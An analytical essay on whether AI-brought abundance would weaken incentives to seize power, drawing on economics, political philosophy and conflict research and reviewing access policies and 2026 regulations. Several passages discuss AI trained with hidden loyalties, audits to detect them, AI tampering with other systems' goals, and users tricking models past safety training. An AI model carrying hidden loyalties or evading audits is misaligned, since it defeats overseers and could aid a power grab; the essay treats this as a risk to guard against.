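Catalini and colleagues expect status to become a large part of an economy with advanced AI. They divide that economy into three parts. In the solvable economy, AI makes anything measurable very cheap, such as a taxi ride without a driver. In the verified economy, people pay someone to take responsibility for work AI has done, as when a doctor checks a diagnosis and answers for mistakes. In the status games economy, people pay for things because they are scarce, and often because a human made them.

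A hand-knitted scarf might become a luxury because it takes so long to knit, and live theatre might be worth more because the actors can fail. People might also pay for somebody's undivided attention when a machine could talk to them more cheaply. This part of the paper is theoretical and has no data on consumers. If its prediction is right, much future rivalry will be harmless, because people who want to outdo their neighbours will do it by buying things like these.

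It also supports an objection to the idea that scarce rank must lead to struggles for power. If a thousand people compete in a single ranking, 999 of them won't come first, but if they compete in a thousand rankings, each of them could come first in one. A champion runner doesn't lose status because her neighbour is better at chess, and people can always invent new sports and prizes.

The objection works well for many kinds of status, provided that people care about different rankings, which may be harder in an unequal society. *Income Inequality and Status Anxiety* used European survey data from 2002 to 2010 and found that people cared more about status in countries with greater income inequality, and also when inequality in their own country grew. This was true of every income group. The link may have other causes, but it suggests that if AI made a few owners extremely rich, the ranking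 by money could become more important to everyone just as goods became plentiful.

The objection is weaker for political power, because whoever holds it can control the other rankings. A chess champion can't stop anyone from entering a race, but a ruler can close chess clubs, cancel races and imprison playwrights. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argues in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that inequality in one part of life does less harm if people can't convert success there into advantages everywhere else. Power over shared rules is very easy to convert into other advantages, so people who want those advantages have a reason to want power too.

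Countries can create more public offices by dividing their territory. A country with fifty self-governing regions has fifty governors, and an ambitious politician who loses one election can run elsewhere. But this spreads power only while nobody in the central government can dismiss the governors. People can also seek status in separate rankings, such as among violinists, but this doesn't help a government that fears an attack, because excelling at music doesn't make its people safer.

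Most people might be happy with status in a smaller group. Far fewer people would then have a reason to seek power, but the few who still wanted the final say might include some who already controlled a great deal of AI.

### Plenty at another person's discretion

Even people who don't care about rank have a reason to care who has the final say. Suppose a ruler's machines supply every citizen with a house, food and excellent medical care, but the citizens have no right to any of it, and the ruler can cut off anyone with a single instruction.

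The philosopher Philip Pettit gave an influential account of this kind of dependence in *Republicanism* (1997). Pettit holds that one person dominates another if they can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if they never do. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the person interfering to take the other's interests and opinions into account.

Pettit's example is a slave with a kind master. The master never beats the slave or forbids him anything, so the slave may live much as he likes, but only because the master allows it. The slave has good reason to flatter the master, watch his moods and keep any criticism to himself. A larger allowance would make the slave more comfortable but no less dependent. A tax, by contrast, interferes with what people do with their money, but it need not dominate them if they can challenge it in court and vote out the government that imposed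 it.

Control of machines can create this dependence even if the machines earn their owner nothing. Song notes that ownership may bring political influence and the ability to exclude people, neither of which depends on collecting rent. Even if computing power became so plentiful that nobody would pay for it, the owner of the data centre that runs a town's hospital could still shut the centre down.

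Other philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, argue that freedom depends on how likely interference is, not on whether it is possible. On their view, a slave whose master will almost certainly remain kind has lost less freedom than Pettit suggests. But even a small yearly risk adds up for people who depend on someone all their lives. If there is a 2% chance each year that a ruler turns hostile or a hostile successor takes over, the chance of this happening within fifty years is about 64%. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the fifty-year chance is about 5%. Citizens may find it very hard to tell which of these risks they face.

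Nobody is completely safe from other people. A majority in a democracy could vote to take away a minority's property, but it would have to persuade millions of people and overcome the courts, and officials might refuse to carry out the decision. The ruler in the example would only have to give one instruction to a machine to do the same.

People who depend on a ruler in this way have a reason to seek power even without greed or a wish for rank, since power could help them keep what they already have. In the inequality for when misuse is worthwhile, dependence lowers B, the value of restraint, because the ruler may take away everything they would keep by holding back. A minister who lives in great comfort but could lose it all if the president became suspicious might therefore consider a coup. If courts that the president couldn't dismiss protected the minister's home and income, B would be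 higher, even though the minister would be no richer.

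## Whether plenty weakens the motive to seize power

The best reason to expect plenty to weaken the motive to seize power is that people who might seize it would already have most of what they want. A minister with a secure home and income would have less to gain from a coup in a very rich country than in a poor one. This argument assumes that people have satiable preferences, meaning that each further unit of resources benefits them less than the last. For example, a house would matter far more to a homeless person than to a billionaire who already owns 39.

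Suppose a minister receives a tenth of what her country produces, and a coup would give her all of it. Suppose also that c units of resources are worth 100c / (c + 1) to her, so no amount is worth more than 100. If the country produces 10 units, a successful coup would raise her share from 1 unit to 10, and its value to her from 50 to 91. If the country produces 1,000 units, a successful coup would raise her share from 100 units to 1,000, but its value only from 99.0 to 99.9. A slight moral reluctance would then be enough to stop her, even if she were certain to succeed.

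*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds an argument that applies even to people who always want more. If rivals have to cooperate to reach abundance safely, a smaller share of an enormous total can be more than they could expect to win by fighting. For example, suppose two countries would split 1,000 units equally if they cooperated, while a war would leave only 200 for the winner. Each country would get 500 units by cooperating, but an average of 100 by fighting with even odds.

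Rising incomes may also make whole societies more careful. The same paper cites research finding that richer societies spend more on safety, go to war less and are more likely to become democratic. One reason is that as people get richer, they become willing to pay much more for a longer life, because they can enjoy their wealth only while they are alive.

### A secure share or a gamble

Suppose a general can either keep a secure 10% of 1,000,000 units of resources or gamble on a 30% chance of taking all of them. If she values every unit equally, the gamble is worth about three times as much as the secure share. If value is logarithmic, each doubling of her resources adds the same amount of value, so going from 1 unit to 2 is worth as much as going from 500,000 to 1,000,000.

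| How she values resources | What failure leaves her | Value of the secure share | Value of the gamble | Chance of success she would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 unit | 100,000 | 300,000 | 10% |
| Linear | 5% of the total | 100,000 | 335,000 | 5% |
| Logarithmic | 1 unit | 11.5 | 4.1 | 83% |
| Logarithmic | 5% of the total | 11.5 | 11.7 | 23% |

If the value of her holdings grows logarithmically, the general would be foolish to risk ending up with 1 unit. But if failure leaves her 50,000 units, the gamble is slightly better than the secure share. She would go ahead if failure left her more than about 3.7% of the total.

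People may be more cautious than this. Economists measure caution with an index of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for linear value and 1 for logarithmic value. US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4. At 1.4, the general would take the gamble only if failure left her at least 5.6% of the total, so she would turn it down at 5%. Small differences in caution, or in how a country treats failed plotters, can therefore change her decision.

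The effect of growth also depends on whether what a loser keeps grows with the economy. Suppose a general has logarithmic value and failure always leaves her 1 unit. If the total were only 10 units, she would gamble, because her secure share would also be 1 unit. At a total of 100, her secure share would be 10 units, and she would hold back rather than risk it. But if failure always leaves her 5% of the total, the gamble stays ahead by the same 0.2 however rich the country becomes.

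Plenty can reduce what a plotter gains by winning, but it can also make plotting less risky, because a rich country can afford to give defeated plotters a comfortable exile. The country could instead reserve a comfortable retirement for leaders who step down when they should, which would reward restraint without making failure more attractive.

### A ruler who has nothing to fear

Hadshar argues that autocrats repress people partly to protect their own position, so if AI made a ruler's position completely secure, the ruler would no longer have a rational reason to restrict free speech or torture dissidents. Irrational reasons such as spite and fanaticism would remain.

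This argument is about what a ruler does after seizing power, not whether someone would try to seize it. Complete security probably makes seizing power more attractive, since a ruler who can never lose it can enjoy it for longer. People who expect the winner to be harmless may also resist less. A ruler who is nearly secure still has a reason to arrest critics, perhaps a stronger one if a few more arrests would make the position permanent.

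A secure ruler would have no need to hurt people, but also no need to help them. Hadshar warns that even a ruler who began with good intentions would be tempted to abandon them whenever other people's interests became inconvenient, because the ruler would face no consequences.

### When the prize grows

Plenty also makes a country a more valuable thing to own. The economist Gordon Tullock's 1980 model of contests describes how rivals respond to a larger prize. Each rival spends resources on the contest, and a rival's chance of winning equals its share of all the spending. If a rival spends x, the others together spend y, and the prize is worth V, the rival's expected gain is

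V × x / (x + y) − x

When n equal rivals each choose the best response to the others, each of them spends

(n − 1)V / n²

Two rivals for a prize worth 100 spend 25 each, or half its value in total. If the prize is worth 1,000, they spend 250 each. With five rivals, each spends 16% of the prize's value, and together they spend 80%.

This model doesn't refute the satiation argument, because V measures how much the rivals value winning, which can differ from the amount of wealth at stake. If the economy grows a hundredfold but its rulers already have all they want, V may hardly rise. In the model, spending grows if V grows, but whether V grows depends on people's preferences.

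Rivals may also value power very differently. Suppose one of two rivals still values the prize at 100, while the other is comfortable and values it at 10. In the model, the comfortable rival spends less than 1, while the ambitious one spends about 8 and wins 91% of the time. Plenty makes the contest much less wasteful, reducing total spending from 50 to about 9, but it also makes victory easier for the rival who wants power most.

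Comfortable people have more reason to resist than this example suggests. Someone with no wish to rule may still care a lot about who does, because a hostile ruler could take everything they have. Their V includes the value of avoiding that ruler, and plenty may raise V by giving them more to protect.

### Fear and promises that nobody can enforce

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes named three main causes of quarrel: competition for gain, distrust (which he called "diffidence"), and the wish for glory. Plenty could weaken competition for material gain. It would do less to weaken the wish for glory, which depends largely on standing above others, and it wouldn't necessarily make people trust each other.

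Suppose a leader values peace at 100, attacking first at 60, and being attacked first at 0. She does better to attack if she thinks there is more than a 40% chance that her rival will. If plenty raises the value of peace to 200 while the value of attacking first stays at 60, that threshold rises to 70%. But if attacking first also becomes twice as valuable, because there is more to capture, the threshold returns to 40%.

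Trustworthy leaders can also have trouble keeping the peace when the balance of power is shifting. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A country that expects to become stronger may promise not to exploit its strength, but it will have a reason to break that promise later, and no higher authority can enforce it.

Suppose two countries expect to produce 1,000 units between them over the coming years, 100 of them this year. The leading country has a 70% chance of winning a war today, and each side would lose 50 units by fighting. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.7 × 1,000 − 50 = 650 units to the leading country. A year from now, its rival will have better AI and an 80% chance of winning. The rival could then expect 0.8 × 900 − 50 = 670 units from a war, so it would accept nothing less in a negotiation. That would leave the leading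 country at most 230 of the remaining 900 units. Even if it also took everything produced this year, it would get only 330 by waiting.

Both countries would prefer a peaceful division in which the leading country got 680 and its rival 320. But the leading country can't rely on such an agreement, because its rival would want to renegotiate next year. Multiplying every number by ten makes both countries richer without making the agreement any more reliable.

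Plenty weakens the motive to attack if war would destroy much of it. If a war cost each side 400 instead of 50, fighting now would be worth only 300 to the leading country. Its rival would also have less to gain from a war next year, so waiting could be worth as much as 680. A country whose wealth is in fragile data centres and power stations may therefore have more to fear from war than one whose wealth is underground.

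AI might also make promises easier to enforce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that new technology could let rivals check each other's compliance without exposing their secrets. AI negotiators could read confidential information from both sides, report only the agreement they reached, and forget the rest. Both governments would first have to trust the negotiators, which could be difficult if one government had built the AI.

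A promise to share would be easier to obtain before anyone knew who was going to win. In a scenario from the same paper, the United States and China agree in advance to share the benefits of superintelligence. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources to a 20% chance of everything. Once one of them had won, it would have no reason to agree, so the promise would have to be binding by then. The guarantee is less attractive to a leader who values power and resources linearly, because the two options are then worth the same.

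### Aims without a limit

Some people may have resource-linear preferences, meaning that they value each additional unit of resources as much as the one before. Such people need not be greedy. For example, someone who wants to prevent as much suffering as possible may think that helping two million people is twice as good as helping one million. A ruler who wants to build as many temples as possible has similar preferences, as does a collector who can never own enough.

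In the general's gamble, a person with linear value needed only a 10% chance of winning everything to take the bet, even though failure would leave them almost nothing. More wealth doesn't make this person more cautious, because the thousandth unit of wealth matters as much to them as the first.

The resources at stake could far exceed those on Earth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the number of galaxies that people could possibly reach at about 10 billion, each with around 100 billion stars, which is more than 100 billion stars for every person alive. Most people would have no use for more than one, but someone whose aims grow with resources could want them all. If star systems were as easy to defend as the paper suggests, whoever settled them first might keep them indefinitely.

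These different preferences also make a deal easier to reach. A person with satiable preferences might give up a distant galaxy for a safe and comfortable life on Earth, while a person with linear preferences might accept a smaller share of the Earth in exchange for the galaxy. The deal would still need some way to stop the galaxy's owner from later taking the other person's share. Such a deal also doesn't help two people who want to use the same stars in incompatible ways.

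Ideological aims may not depend on resources at all. If everyone were rich, a ruler who thinks that every country must follow one religion would still not have achieved that aim. AI might make such aims seem more achievable. A human dictator eventually dies, but Hadshar suggests that a government run by AI systems could preserve a dictator's values permanently. This gives fanatics a reason to seize power. It could also tempt decent people who fear that somebody else's values will become permanent. We would now regret it, for example, if the Romans had been able to make slavery permanent.

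It is unclear how many people would risk a great deal for aims like these. Ordinary people's preferences may be a poor guide, because few of them will control an army or a leading AI company. Hadshar thinks people willing to seize power quite likely have other bad traits, though some might take power reluctantly to prevent something worse. If ambitious people are more likely to reach high positions, unlimited aims could be fairly common among those able to act on them, even if they are rare in the population.

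### Before plenty arrives

A person might have to decide whether to seize power long before AI has made everyone rich. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, people could use AI of only intermediate ability to take control of a country or an AI company. They would then control the more powerful AI that came later, so nobody could use it to restore the earlier balance of power.

Expected plenty can still restrain people from seizing power. A general who believes that everyone will be rich in ten years has a reason to wait, as long as she expects to get a share and live to enjoy it. If she doubts either, expecting plenty may encourage her to act, because she thinks the country will soon be worth much more. Leaders who know little about AI might not consider future plenty at all.

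Many of the people best placed to seize power have lived in plenty for years. Hadshar notes that the three richest men in the world are together worth over $1 trillion. People that rich can already buy nearly any material good, so cheaper goods would change their lives very little. Whatever leads them to seek power or refrain from it today will probably still do so when food and housing are almost free. Plenty would make much more difference to the soldiers and engineers whose help they might need.

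### Who gets the extra income

Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2008), in *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals*, model how extra income affects theft and armed conflict. Their economy has two industries, one of which uses more capital per worker than the other, and people can either work in them or live by taking what others produce. More people turn to theft or fighting until it pays no better than work. If N people live this way and together take a share A of all income, this happens when

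A / N = w / Y

Here w is the wage and Y is the income the country would have if everyone worked. Suppose there are 100 people, and N thieves together take a share of 0.02√N, so each additional thief adds less than the one before.

| What happens | Wage | Income of capital owners | Total income if everyone worked | People who steal or fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 100 | 200 | 16 |
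| Workers get 50 more | 1.5 | 100 | 250 | 11 |
| Owners get 50 more | 1 | 150 | 250 | 25 |
| Owners get 70 more and workers lose 20 | 0.8 | 170 | 250 | 39 |
| All incomes double | 2 | 200 | 400 | 16 |

The country becomes equally rich in the three middle rows, but has more than three times as many thieves when wages fall as when workers get all the gains. Higher wages make honest work more attractive, while higher profits give thieves more to steal. If all incomes double, these effects cancel out.

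The model also implies that giving everybody the same income, whether they work or steal, would not reduce theft, because people would receive the money either way. Dal Bó and Dal Bó find that subsidising wages with a tax on capital would work better. However, the people in the model choose whichever activity pays more and never become satisfied, so the model leaves out the effect that optimists about abundance rely on.

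Colombia offers a test of the model. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas (2013) studied violence in more than 950 Colombian municipalities from 1988 to 2005, during the civil war between left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government. When the world price of coffee or oil changed, they compared the change in violence in municipalities that produced more of that commodity with the change in those that produced less. Coffee takes a lot of labour to grow, while oil takes little to extract. Events in one municipality hardly affect world prices, so local violence is unlikely to have caused the price changes.

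Coffee prices fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. As a result, the average coffee-growing municipality had 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks, 22% more clashes and 14% more deaths than other areas. Wages and working hours also fell more in places that grew more coffee, which suggests that poorer farm workers had more reason to join an armed group. Dube and Vargas used satellite data to check whether farmers had switched to coca, the plant used to make cocaine, and found that coffee areas had not planted more of it than others.

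Oil had the opposite effect. Its price rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, which led to 14% more paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality. Local governments there received more oil revenue, and armed groups kidnapped more politicians and community leaders. Coal and gold followed the same pattern as oil, while sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco followed the same pattern as coffee.

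Higher oil revenue also affected who won office in Colombia. *Do Natural Resources Influence Who Comes to Power, and How?* (Carreri and Dube, 2015) found that when the oil price rose, politicians affiliated with right-wing paramilitaries won legislative seats more often in oil-producing municipalities, and elections there became less competitive. Both changes suggest that armed groups wanted control of local government more when it had more money.

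Studies of other countries mostly point the same way. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2020) covers 46 natural experiments on prices and armed conflict. Across all commodities, higher prices had no detectable effect on conflict, but a rise of one standard deviation in farm prices lowered conflict by 0.021 standard deviations, and the same rise in oil prices increased it by 0.010.

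These effects are small on average, though they can be important where one crop dominates. Blair and colleagues calculate that the 190% rise in coffee prices between 1993 and 1998 cut attacks in coffee-growing areas of Peru and Colombia by 55%. The result for oil is more reliable than the one for farming. When Blair and colleagues allowed the true effect to differ between studies, the estimate for farming fell to 0.009 and was no longer statistically significant. Some crops need more machinery than others, which may explain part of the variation. In one study, higher banana prices increased conflict only where large plantations grew the bananas.

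Income from AI may resemble income from oil more than income from coffee, because data centres employ few people. On this evidence, an AI boom that enriched chip owners while lowering wages would be unlikely to reduce violence. But the countries in these studies were on average only 40% as wealthy as the world as a whole, and far more prone to conflict. Someone who joins a militia because farming no longer pays might behave differently with a secure and comfortable income.

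The model also assumes that theft and fighting are more labour-intensive than the rest of the economy. If machines did the fighting, falling wages would no longer make an army much cheaper, and rising wages would no longer deprive it of recruits. The evidence on wages therefore applies best to people who would do the harmful work themselves, such as swindlers who steal from pensioners. It is less relevant to the head of an AI company, who would not be choosing between a coup and wage work. The evidence on oil is more relevant to that person, since it concerns what happens when control becomes more valuable.

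### Coups in rich countries

Coups are rare in stable democracies, and Hadshar notes that democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship either. Income seems to matter. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported in 1997 that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975. The satiation argument predicts this, since politicians in a rich democracy can lose an election and still live very well.

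But rich democracies have other protections besides wealth, and in a rich country without them, plenty may not be enough. In 1995, the crown prince of Qatar deposed his father, the emir, while his father was abroad. The prince was already extremely wealthy and next in line for the throne. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but a shortage of material goods can't easily explain this one.

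In the Qatari case, the winner gained authority that no amount of wealth could have bought him while his father ruled. In a democracy, someone who wants authority can run for office again after losing. Rich democracies may therefore have few coups as much because losers can run again as because they live comfortably.

### A weaker motive that still remains

Abundance would probably weaken the incentive to seize power, though it might not remove it. People whose wants can be satisfied would have little to gain from a coup if they had a secure share of a very large total. The rarity of coups in rich democracies is consistent with this, though other protections may also contribute. The incentive would weaken much less if somebody else could take their share away.

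Even if AI brings plenty, some people would still have an incentive to seize power. They include leaders who fear a rival they can't trust, people whose aims have no limit, and anyone who could take power before the plenty arrived. The risk remains even if only a few of them are in a position to act.

Even a partly weakened incentive would greatly reduce the risk that someone tries. Suppose that 20 people in the world have the means to seize power, and that each has a 5% chance of trying within a decade. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tries is 64%. If plenty cut each person's chance by three quarters, the overall chance would fall to 22%.

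## How spreading or restricting access changes the incentives

Even in a world of abundance, some people would have a reason to seize power, but their ability to do so would depend partly on who can use the best AI. Wider access makes it harder for one company or ruler to overpower everyone else, because their opponents have similar AI. It also helps more people who want to kill or steal. Restricting access means fewer people can misuse AI, but it increases the advantage of those who still have it.

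Suppose a model could help its holder seize a country and also help an attacker make a weapon. Suppose too that if one organisation holds the model, there is a 20% chance that its leaders seize power within ten years. With n holders, the chance of a seizure is 20% / n, because they can obstruct one another, but each holder has a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker use the model.

| Organisations with the model | Chance that someone seizes power | Chance of an attack | Chance of either | The same if safeguards stop 99 attacks in 100 |
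|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 2% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 9.5% | 9.7% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 63% | 63% | 1% |

If A is the risk of a seizure with one holder and b is the risk of an attack from each holder, the total is roughly A / n + bn while both risks are small. It is lowest when

n = √(A / b)

Without safeguards, total risk is lowest, at 2.8%, when about 14 organisations have access to powerful AI. Safeguards cut that minimum to 0.28% and raise the safest number of organisations to about 141.

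These numbers are invented, and adding them counts a dictatorship and an attack as equally bad. The risk of a seizure of power may also fall more slowly than the table shows, because ten organisations that rent their chips from the same company could do little to obstruct that company.

### How strict the conflict is

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find a similar trade-off in how developers train AI. Training a model to be helpful and honest makes it follow its users' wishes more closely, which raises p, the chance of success, for a user with bad aims. Training it to be harmless works against this, but users keep finding ways around such training. Anyone who can type questions can try to trick a model into breaking its rules, but only someone with the model's weights can edit its internal workings.

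The trade-off is weaker if a model doesn't take on every new goal its owner adopts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which a model's goals match its owner's now but may not later, from dynamic alignment, in which they keep matching as the owner's goals change. A president who decides in her third year to cancel an election would get less help from military AI that still had her goals from her first year. But those goals would be hard to correct if they turned out to be bad.

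Some measures, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call uniform improvements, could reduce the danger from both misuse and misaligned AI. Their examples include slowing the race between developers, requiring outsiders to assess a model before its release, and holding companies liable for the harm their AI causes. They also suggest that companies check who their customers are. It is less clear that this would reduce the risk of concentrated power, because a record of who uses AI and for what would help a government looking for its critics.

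Companies can also separate dangerous abilities from ordinary ones, as OpenAI did when it kept advanced hacking out of the public version of GPT-6 Astra. Wide access to legal advice or medical explanations helps very few people kill. The conflict between preventing misuse and preventing concentration of power is hardest to avoid for abilities such as hacking and weapons design, which are dangerous in one person's hands and could also decide a struggle for power.

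### Who wants access wide or narrow

Dean Ball wants a balance of power rather than the greatest possible decentralisation. He compares this with the American constitution, whose framers expected people to seek power and so designed it to set their ambitions against one another. He thinks the balance is wrong if any malicious individual can easily harm thousands or millions of people, if individuals lack broad access to and control over the tools they use, or if a few companies control the economy.

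Ball would limit collective restrictions to a small category of serious risks and otherwise favour individuals and small organisations. When an AI system does something that could injure bystanders or damage their property, he wants investigators to be able to trace it to a responsible person or organisation. He also wants people to be free to use AI anonymously in many settings. He admits that his principles are in tension and does not say in the essay where the limits should fall.

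Supporters of open-weight models often make a commercial argument. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want American developers to publish their weights to avoid losing customers to Chinese competitors. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model and declined in July to endorse them. The argument about power is stronger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that keeping powerful AI in a few hands risks an enormous concentration of power, and that published weights let independent researchers with little money study a model's safety.

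In an August interview that Wheatley describes, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also worried that a handful of companies or people would control AI and nobody else would have a say. He thought fear of AI escaping human control could help bring this about, because frightened people might give up a lot of liberty for safety.

In October, Altman described three possible endings of the AI race to his staff. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI, Including One Where a Single Firm* broke the story, and Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026) gives the details:

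- An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency audits the most powerful systems before release and monitors the use of computing power.
- The leading laboratories merge into one organisation, like the European physics laboratory CERN. Altman called this the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.
- One company builds AI that improves itself, becomes richer than its rivals, and cuts off their supply of chips. Altman named this after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI safety, and called it terrible.

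Infobae reports that Altman seemed to favour the international body, and that OpenAI plans to choose a path within a year. OpenAI publicly proposed something similar in 2023. But according to Inc. Russia, Altman also said that few proposals for limiting the speed of AI development were workable, and that OpenAI must not fall behind its rivals. His wish to stay ahead doesn't make his warnings about a single winner wrong, but it does give him a reason to prefer rules that his company can accept.

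There are serious arguments for central control. Hadshar grants that a developer without competitors would have no commercial pressure to neglect safety, and that far fewer people could make biological weapons if only one organisation had the necessary AI. If one country held all the power, the risk of war between great powers would disappear. But she argues that regulation, international agreements and better safety research could reduce the same dangers without a monopoly. Competing to become the sole developer could also make everyone more reckless.

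### What each proposal changes

Most proposals weaken one person's incentive for misuse but risk strengthening another's. The letters in the table are the terms of the misuse inequality: p is the chance of success, G is the value of success, F is what the person is left with after failing, c is the cost, and B is the value of restraint.

| Proposal | Whose incentive it weakens | How | Whose incentive it may strengthen |
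|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Heads of leading companies | Lower p, as opponents have similar AI | Criminals and lone attackers, through lower c |
| Release to defenders first | Attackers | Lower p, as fewer flaws remain | The developer and its partners, through higher p |
| Sharing with several public bodies | Heads of government and of companies | Lower p, as more people can detect a plot | Thieves, who have more places to steal from |
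| Selling every model used internally | Heads of companies | Lower p, as they lose exclusive use | Buyers who want to do harm, through lower c |
| AI that obeys the law | Anyone in command of AI workers | Higher c, as they need human helpers again | Whoever can change the law |
| Outside audits | Insiders who plan hidden loyalties | More chance of ending up with F | Auditors who could abuse what they learn |
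| Shared ownership of AI income | People tempted by money, including helpers | Higher B | Whoever could take over the fund, through higher G |
| One public or international project | Rival companies and outside attackers | Lower p and higher c | Whoever runs it, through higher p and G |

Open release could deter a seizure of power that is only just worth attempting. In the earlier example, when costs were 2, the official needed a chance of success above about 18% to gain from trying. If opponents with good open-weight models cut the official's chance from 25% to 15%, the official does better to leave office. But Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, give two reasons why open models may not spread power. The best closed models may stay ahead, and people may need a lot of capital to use or profit from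 the open ones.

An open release can protect the company that makes it from competition. In a 2022 email to OpenAI's board, Altman proposed releasing a language model that people could run on their own computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to find funding. Willison (2026) quotes the email, which was a court exhibit. Investors have little reason to fund a new model that is no better than a free one.

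Releasing a model to defenders first gives them a head start, but the developer chooses who counts as a defender, and a bank that can use the model to find flaws in its own systems can also find them in a competitor's. Keeping the head start short limits this advantage. A long period of exclusive access would make it easier to seize power, especially if the defenders included one government's intelligence agency but nobody who oversees it.

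Hadshar suggests sharing the best capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise sharing them with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. If each body has an even chance of missing a plot, three independent bodies will all miss it only one time in eight. But if all three rely on AI from the company behind the plot, they may miss it together. Sharing the model's weights would also create more targets for thieves. If each of five bodies has a 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is nearly 10%. The bodies could instead use the model through the company's service, but the company would still control it.

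Cotra's rule on selling internal models would help a company's customers and rivals keep up with its own staff, but it conflicts with releasing dangerous models to defenders first. Under the rule, Anthropic would have had to sell Claude Mythos Preview to everyone in April or stop using it. A law could allow a delay for safety work, but even a short delay would matter if AI improved very quickly. After a four-week delay, the staff's models would be about 1.2 times as capable as the customers' if capability doubled every four months, and 4 times as capable if it doubled every two weeks.

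A company could also obey such a law while charging a price that almost nobody could pay. Even at a fair price, customers might be able to run ten copies while the company ran a million. The law would work much better against a secret lead in model quality than against a lead in computing power.

Cotra prefers this rule to keeping several companies evenly matched, which would be hard to arrange and would leave them less time for safety work. She also proposes training AI to obey the law instead of the company that makes it, with internal controls that stop the chief executive from secretly training it to do something else. An official whose AI refused to help with a coup would again need human helpers. If needing them raised the cost of an attempt from 2 back to 10, an attempt with a 20% chance of success would no longer be worthwhile.

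People seeking power might try to control the law that AI obeys. If AI obeyed whatever the law currently said, a ruler who controlled the legislature could redirect an army by passing a bill. If it obeyed only the law as it stood when training ended, it could refuse to enforce a good reform passed later. Developers could train it to respect basic constitutional limits that ordinary legislation can't remove, but someone would still have to decide how it should interpret them in a disputed case, such as a contested election.

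Audits for hidden loyalties would not need to be very reliable to deter a plotter. In the earlier example, secretly loyal AI stopped being worthwhile once the chance of discovery exceeded about 30%. If each audit finds a hidden loyalty only one time in five, but the plotter's models have to pass two independent audits, the chance of discovery is 36%. The audits would fail if the company could choose lenient auditors or give them a different model from the one it sold. Hadshar points out that audits would also help detect AI systems that had tampered with other systems' goals, so they would reduce the danger from misaligned AI.

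Sharing the income from AI gives more people something to lose. Vincent and colleagues propose that journalists, researchers and other producers of information bargain jointly with AI companies. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition drives its price towards zero. Suppose a developer would pay up to £10 million for a newspaper archive, and either of two would do. The newspapers will undercut each other if they negotiate separately, but together they can demand much more.

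The newspapers could also ask for limits on how companies use the resulting AI. This would restore some of the power to refuse that workers lose when machines replace them. Vincent and colleagues want governments to clarify or relax competition laws that might forbid such bargaining. The newspapers' power would last only as long as developers needed new human-made information and could not get it elsewhere. Higher income would do little to deter someone who already has plenty of money and wants to rule.

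A single project would prevent companies from racing each other, but whoever controlled it would have no rival of equal power. In a fictional scenario from Hadshar, the American government merges the country's AI development into one project under a council of nine. The leading company gets only three seats, but it also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. Its models draft the proposals and assess the options, so the company gradually gets its way on every important decision. More governments would oversee an international project, but they would be in a similar position if all their advice came from the AI they were supposed to supervise.

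### The rules at the end of 2026

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of this kind. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, examine models directly, order companies to withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

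These powers resemble outside audits and, on a regional scale, the international inspectorate that Altman described. But most of the duties apply only once a company puts a model on the market, and the Act exempts military and national security uses. It is therefore weakest against a company that uses its best model only internally and a government that uses AI against its own citizens.

American states mostly rely on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. Developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but the law as passed in 2025 doesn't require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers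 to publish safety plans and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. These laws make secret plans to misuse AI riskier, especially by protecting employees who might report them, but they don't require anyone to search a model for hidden loyalties.

The White House accord that President Trump and heads of AI companies signed in September goes further on paper. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to monitor their models' abilities with internal teams, work with independent auditors, and set up an independent committee to supervise those teams. The White House said in December that the teams and auditors should be in place by the end of the year and that the committee should meet by 31 January 2027. These commitments closely resemble the proposal for outside audits, but they are voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding, but a company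 that broke it would not be fined and would risk only embarrassment.

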